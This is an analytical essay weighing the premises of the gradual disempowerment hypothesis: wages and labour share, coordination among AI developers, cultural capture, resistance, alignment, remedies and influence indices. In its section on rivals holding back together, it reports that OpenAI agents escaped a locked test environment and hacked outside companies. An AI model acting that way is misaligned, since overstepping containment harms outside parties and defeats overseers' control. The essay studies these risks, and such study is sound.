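The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together a 59% chance. At 70% each, the chance falls to 17%. Moderate disagreement about each premise can therefore lead to sharp disagreement about the conclusion.

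### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People are relatively disempowered if their share of influence shrinks, even if they still live well, and absolutely disempowered if they can no longer get what they need to live.

Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while total wages grow from 60 to 90. Workers can buy 50% more, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 9%. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also distinguishes wages from labour's share, and points out that in the simplest models, wages rise even after machines can do everything people can. Rising pay would therefore be evidence against absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment.

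In a comment on Kulveit's forum announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett argues that relative disempowerment could be good if it happened peacefully. He points out that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and few people now regret it. But aristocrats lost their power to other people, who needed food, clean air and a tolerable climate as much as they did. AI systems might not share these needs. If they or their owners controlled most of the economy, they could outbid everyone else for land and energy, and relative disempowerment could become absolute.

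### Why institutions serve people

Countries that depend on oil revenue partly test the first premise. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by AI taxes with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. A government funded this way has less reason to please its citizens because it doesn't depend on their work for revenue. The paper overstates the consequences when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many of them live comfortably but have little say in government, so these countries are better examples of relative disempowerment.

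Norway is a counterexample. It has a great deal of oil money and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work. Both examples suggest that laws, habits and votes can protect people whose labour a government doesn't need. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and its army, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire. No society has yet relied on laws and habits alone, so neither example shows how long those protections would last.

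*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's premise that institutions serve people reasonably well today. If they don't, people have less influence to lose, but also weaker means of preventing further losses.

### How long human work stays necessary

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the loss of wages with a chart based on a model by the economists Korinek and Suh. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the chart follows only one of the model's scenarios. In that scenario, there is a limit to how complex useful tasks can get, so AI eventually does them all and labour's share of income collapses. In another, tasks can keep getting more complex, and people keep their share, at least at first. The second premise therefore depends on an assumption about future work that nobody can yet check.

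Until AI can do everything, the tasks it can't do become bottlenecks. Suppose designing a pump takes ten hours, and AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost. The designer can finish ten designs in the time one used to take. If customers want that many, the hour she still spends on each one is the scarce part of the job, and she may earn more. Her pay is likely to collapse only when AI takes over the last hour too.

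High pay doesn't guarantee influence, though. The designer has real authority over the product if she spends her hour choosing between designs, but she may also be paid well to sign a safety form that the law requires a person to sign, without making the decision herself.

People might find work even if AI became better at everything. Forethought compares this with trade between countries. Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world, and people could likewise gain from trading with machines, as long as the machines aren't better at every task by the same proportion. But Italians have their own land and resources, so the comparison is reassuring only if people keep the land, energy and tools they would need to work for themselves. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that even if comparative advantage and bottlenecks keep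 people employed, the labour market could become worse for them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, predicts that people will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI that works alone. If so, institutions will keep depending on some people long after they have stopped depending on others. The influence that some people lose early on would go to other people, which may make these losses harder to recognise as a threat to everyone.

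### Whether rivals can hold back together

Competition can make a firm drop checks it would rather keep, and it could put similar pressure on AI developers and governments. But there are far fewer leading developers and governments than firms. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and states. They would face the same choice repeatedly, so they could reach a stable agreement to hold back.

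The earlier example of two pump makers shows when this works. Each earns 100 a year while both keep their checks. A firm that secretly drops its checks earns 110 a year until the other notices and drops its own, after which both earn 90. If the other firm takes a year to notice, the cheater gains 10 once and loses 10 in every later year, so each firm will keep its checks if it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. If noticing takes three years, that threshold rises to 79%.

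Cooperation is therefore easier when rivals can quickly see what each other is doing. It also requires that cheaters have something to lose later. If the first company to automate AI research gained a permanent lead, the others could no longer punish it.

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies publicly said they were in this position. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic in June became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

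A week later, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of that automation. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they want the ability to slow down if necessary, not a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement. The signatories disagree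 among themselves.

The statement supports the premise about competition, since people who work at these companies describe the pressure themselves. It is also evidence against the idea that society will drift into disempowerment without noticing. The proposed tools would presumably include ways to check what each developer is doing, which would make cheating less attractive. But signing a statement requires little of the signatories, and their support for being able to slow down doesn't show that they would agree on when to do it.

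In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI appealed directly to the companies to work together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they argued that coordinated efforts to pace AI development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The employees, by contrast, had wanted the federal government's help.

Neither appeal would do much about delegation in ordinary offices, because both concern how fast a few companies develop stronger models. Even if every developer agreed on a pace and kept to it, the pump maker could still raise its agent's €5,000 limit.

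Slower progress would still give people more time to see the effects and respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. As an example of AI's speed, he writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

### How losses could spread

People who lose influence at work may still have savings, votes and a public voice. Kulveit and colleagues worry that each of these protections depends on the others. How much this matters depends on how strongly a loss of influence in one area causes losses elsewhere. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on some scale, and each loss causes another half as large. The losses of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20 points. If each loss causes another nine tenths as large, the total is 100. If the original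 loss has no further effects and people win back half of it, only 5 points stay lost. Nobody knows which of these examples is closest to reality.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that economic losses would reach everyone. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and other assets, and could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax more than half of it. The post therefore expects economic power to become concentrated among a few people, but doesn't expect people as a whole to lose it.

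Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. His example is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Monarchs once had a large say in what customs duties to collect and how to spend the revenue. Today's king has almost none, although officials still collect the money in his name, so he has formal authority without real authority. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually, since their opponents executed Charles I and overthrew James II. The example supports the claim that ownership can become nominal more than it supports the claim that this would happen peacefully.

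Another, more practical reply in the same discussion is that someone who loses her savings can go on working, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to live on. If people lived entirely on investments, they would all be in the pensioner's position, and a single bad law or court ruling could do much more harm than it can today.

People could also protect themselves by voting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, points out that even if such corporations controlled much of the economy, people could still elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute its income, especially to those who lose their jobs.

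This is a strong protection as long as officials carry out what voters decide. Kulveit expects AI in government to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge, who would sign whatever the AI prepared. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why those people wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. The experiments on approval suggest one reason, since most of Anthropic's testers let through dangerous commands they could have refused. But many more people usually review a law than a coding command, and some of them are political opponents with good reason to look for mistakes.

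*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes culture as the most dangerous point of failure because it shapes what people want. People notice when they can't find work, but if AI slowly changes their tastes and values, they may feel no loss because they want different things. The co-writing experiments partly support this, since most participants didn't notice bias in the suggestions, but the shifts in opinion were modest and may have faded.

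*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that the harm from AI content will correct itself, because the people harmed will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are doing well. Kulveit answers that this gives too much weight to consumers' choices, because culture largely determines what consumers prefer. Both effects seem plausible, and they may work at different speeds. People can see within months that a friend has become addicted to an app, but they may need decades to see that a generation has lost interest in governing itself.

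Sahoo's version is also hard to test. If people's contentment can be a sign that AI has captured their culture, it can't also count as evidence that AI hasn't. A fair test would need a measure that doesn't depend on how people feel, such as whether communities that use little AI develop different values from similar ones that use a lot.

### Resistance and the way back

In 2025, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a related danger that she calls accumulative risk. In her account, as summarised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), AI causes many harms that a society could survive individually, but together they weaken it until it collapses. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks and biological threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, a wave of AI-assisted bank fraud might do limited damage in a country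 where people trust official announcements, but could start a run on the banks where surveillance and false news had already destroyed that trust.

Kasirzadeh's account ends in collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that might run efficiently while no longer serving people. Steady growth and public order would therefore be evidence against accumulative collapse but compatible with gradual disempowerment.

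Jedlička argues that both accounts leave out counteracting forces. In both, feedback only makes matters worse, and people mostly watch their society decline. He finds this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI when they went on strike in 2023.

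He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union may be better able to cushion job losses, and China's government can more tightly control how companies use AI. People may even change course before powerful AI arrives, because they expect it. Jedlička calls a large change of this kind a "social singularity". "Pacing the Frontier" could be a small early sign of one, since its signatories were reacting partly to systems that nobody had built yet.

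This criticism makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. He also expects workers and investors who depend on AI to defend it.

Another weakness of strikes is that they work only while an employer needs the strikers. Film studios bargained with writers because they needed scripts. If AI could write equally good scripts, writers could still protest and vote, but a strike would no longer hurt the studios. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while institutions still depend on human labour.

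*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for the last premise. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI alone doesn't meet that standard, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules. Klarna and the Chinese lender, for example, returned some work to people although they depended on AI for much of the rest.

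A slow process should also give people time to understand the problem, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that they could use powerful AI to help solve it. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this opportunity might disappear. As *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises the argument, people delegate more because AI is more efficient, their own abilities waste away, and resistance becomes harder.

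This resembles Huang and Vishnoi's model of a buyer who loses her skill, but in that model her skill grew back once she started placing orders herself again. For the loss to be permanent, something would have to stop a whole society from practising again. Competition with other countries might do this, or a government that used AI to suppress opposition. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold back a revolt, according to Jedlička, but they say little about how such a conflict would unfold.

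### AI that serves its users well

An AI is aligned, in one common sense, if it does what the people it works for want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that truthful, aligned AI would warn people who were about to lose their influence and help them keep it. On this view, the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. The post offers a guess, unsupported by data, that all people losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

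The post also argues that AI probably would not stay slightly misaligned for long. If it were mostly trustworthy, companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on the remaining problems. But they would need a reason to. The post later gives the strongest case against this optimism. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and companies and governments may prefer AI that justifies what they are already doing. Truthful AI could then be technically possible but have few buyers.

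Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit accepts that AI would prevent gradual disempowerment if it did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But he thinks AI would not prevent it by doing what its developer wants, even if it resolved conflicts between those wants tolerably well.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows why it matters whom an AI serves. It measures a person's influence by how much an observer can learn from her actions about what happens next. Suppose the buyer can choose any of four suppliers, and the order always goes to the one she picks. Her choice then carries two bits of information, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one supplier out of four. If the agent sends every order to the cheapest supplier whatever she picks, her choice carries no information about where the order goes. She has lost her influence,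 even though all four suppliers are still there and the agent may be serving the managers perfectly.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would solve the problem. It would certainly make it easier for people to take back decisions they had delegated, but someone must have the right to correct the AI and know enough to do so. If those people are a few executives or officials, corrigible AI protects their influence and may increase their power over everyone else. Well-aligned AI therefore seems more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to disempower everyone.

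### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have, limiting how much AI has, strengthening people's means of control, and studying how to keep whole societies, not just individual AI systems, serving people. They don't claim that these measures would be enough, and *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of their paper, states that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

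Governments could limit AI's influence by reserving certain decisions for people or restricting what AI may own. These rules face the same competitive pressure as voluntary restraint unless rival countries adopt them too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that such rules could do harm, because well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people. This is a good reason to review the rules as AI improves, but a weaker reason to do without them, because people can relax a rule more easily than they can recover a lost skill.

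Taxes on AI would help people who lose their wages. The paper on token taxes calls for introducing them before governments lose the incentive to care about their citizens. But a government that relied on this tax revenue would depend on AI companies, much as an oil state depends on oil. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone some of the revenue and requiring them to invest it and live on the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year, but it would still depend on courts to protect their investments.

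Sahoo proposes permanent citizens' assemblies, with rotating members chosen by lot, to strengthen people's control over culture. The assemblies' decisions about cultural uses of AI would bind regulators. Because the assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, and AI companies release products much faster than that, any new kind of product would need permission before release. This would give people a say before habits form, but it would delay many harmless products.

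### Indicators of human influence

Any of these remedies would work better if people could tell how much influence they still had. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, proposes ways to measure this. The measures look for decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. The table applies these ideas to an invented committee of three that decides by majority.

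| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Can AI decide without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | Any two people | No |
| Two people and one AI | Both people, or either person with the AI | No |
| One person and two AIs | The person with either AI, or both AIs | Yes |

The smallest coalition has two members in every row, so its membership, not its size, shows that people lose their veto when the second AI joins. If both AIs run the same model and always agree, they will win every vote. This is close to what Moon and Boudreaux treat as the end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Two people could also form such a coalition, so the measures can detect concentrated human power as well as AI power.

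An AI can also gain influence without a vote. If it chooses which three suppliers an all-human committee considers, the first row still looks safe. Moon and Boudreaux treat this control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose influence. To measure this control, an organisation would have to record which options the AI removed, as well as who voted.

Sahoo's Cultural Human Influence Index is an attempt at a single number for a whole country. It combines four scores, each with a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1:

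index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity.

Production is the share of widely consumed culture created mainly by people, and selection is the share of distribution decisions that people make. Participation measures how much people interact with other people rather than with AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made or AI-selected culture with that of human culture.

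The index can stay the same even when one score changes a lot. Suppose the four weights are equal and the scores, in that order, are 60%, 40%, 80% and 60%, which gives an index of 60%. If people's share of selection falls from 40% to 10% while each of the other scores rises by ten points, the index is still 60%.

Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring a review whenever any one score falls by more than a set amount within 12 months. But if the limit were five points, a score could fall by four points a year for a decade, or 40 points in all, without triggering a review. An indicator of gradual disempowerment needs to compare the present with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous year.

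The selection score has the same weakness as the buyer's approval rate. If an editor approves nearly everything an AI picks, a survey might count those approvals as human decisions. Statisticians could adapt the disagreement test by having some editors choose from the full list without seeing the AI's picks. This would cost more than a survey, but it would measure how much authority editors actually have.

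Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The pump maker's week without its agent would be one such test. A government can't safely stop paying benefits for a week, but it could have one office process a sample of claims without AI, then compare its speed and errors with the automated system's. If the office failed, the government would discover the lost skill while it still had experienced staff who could teach it.
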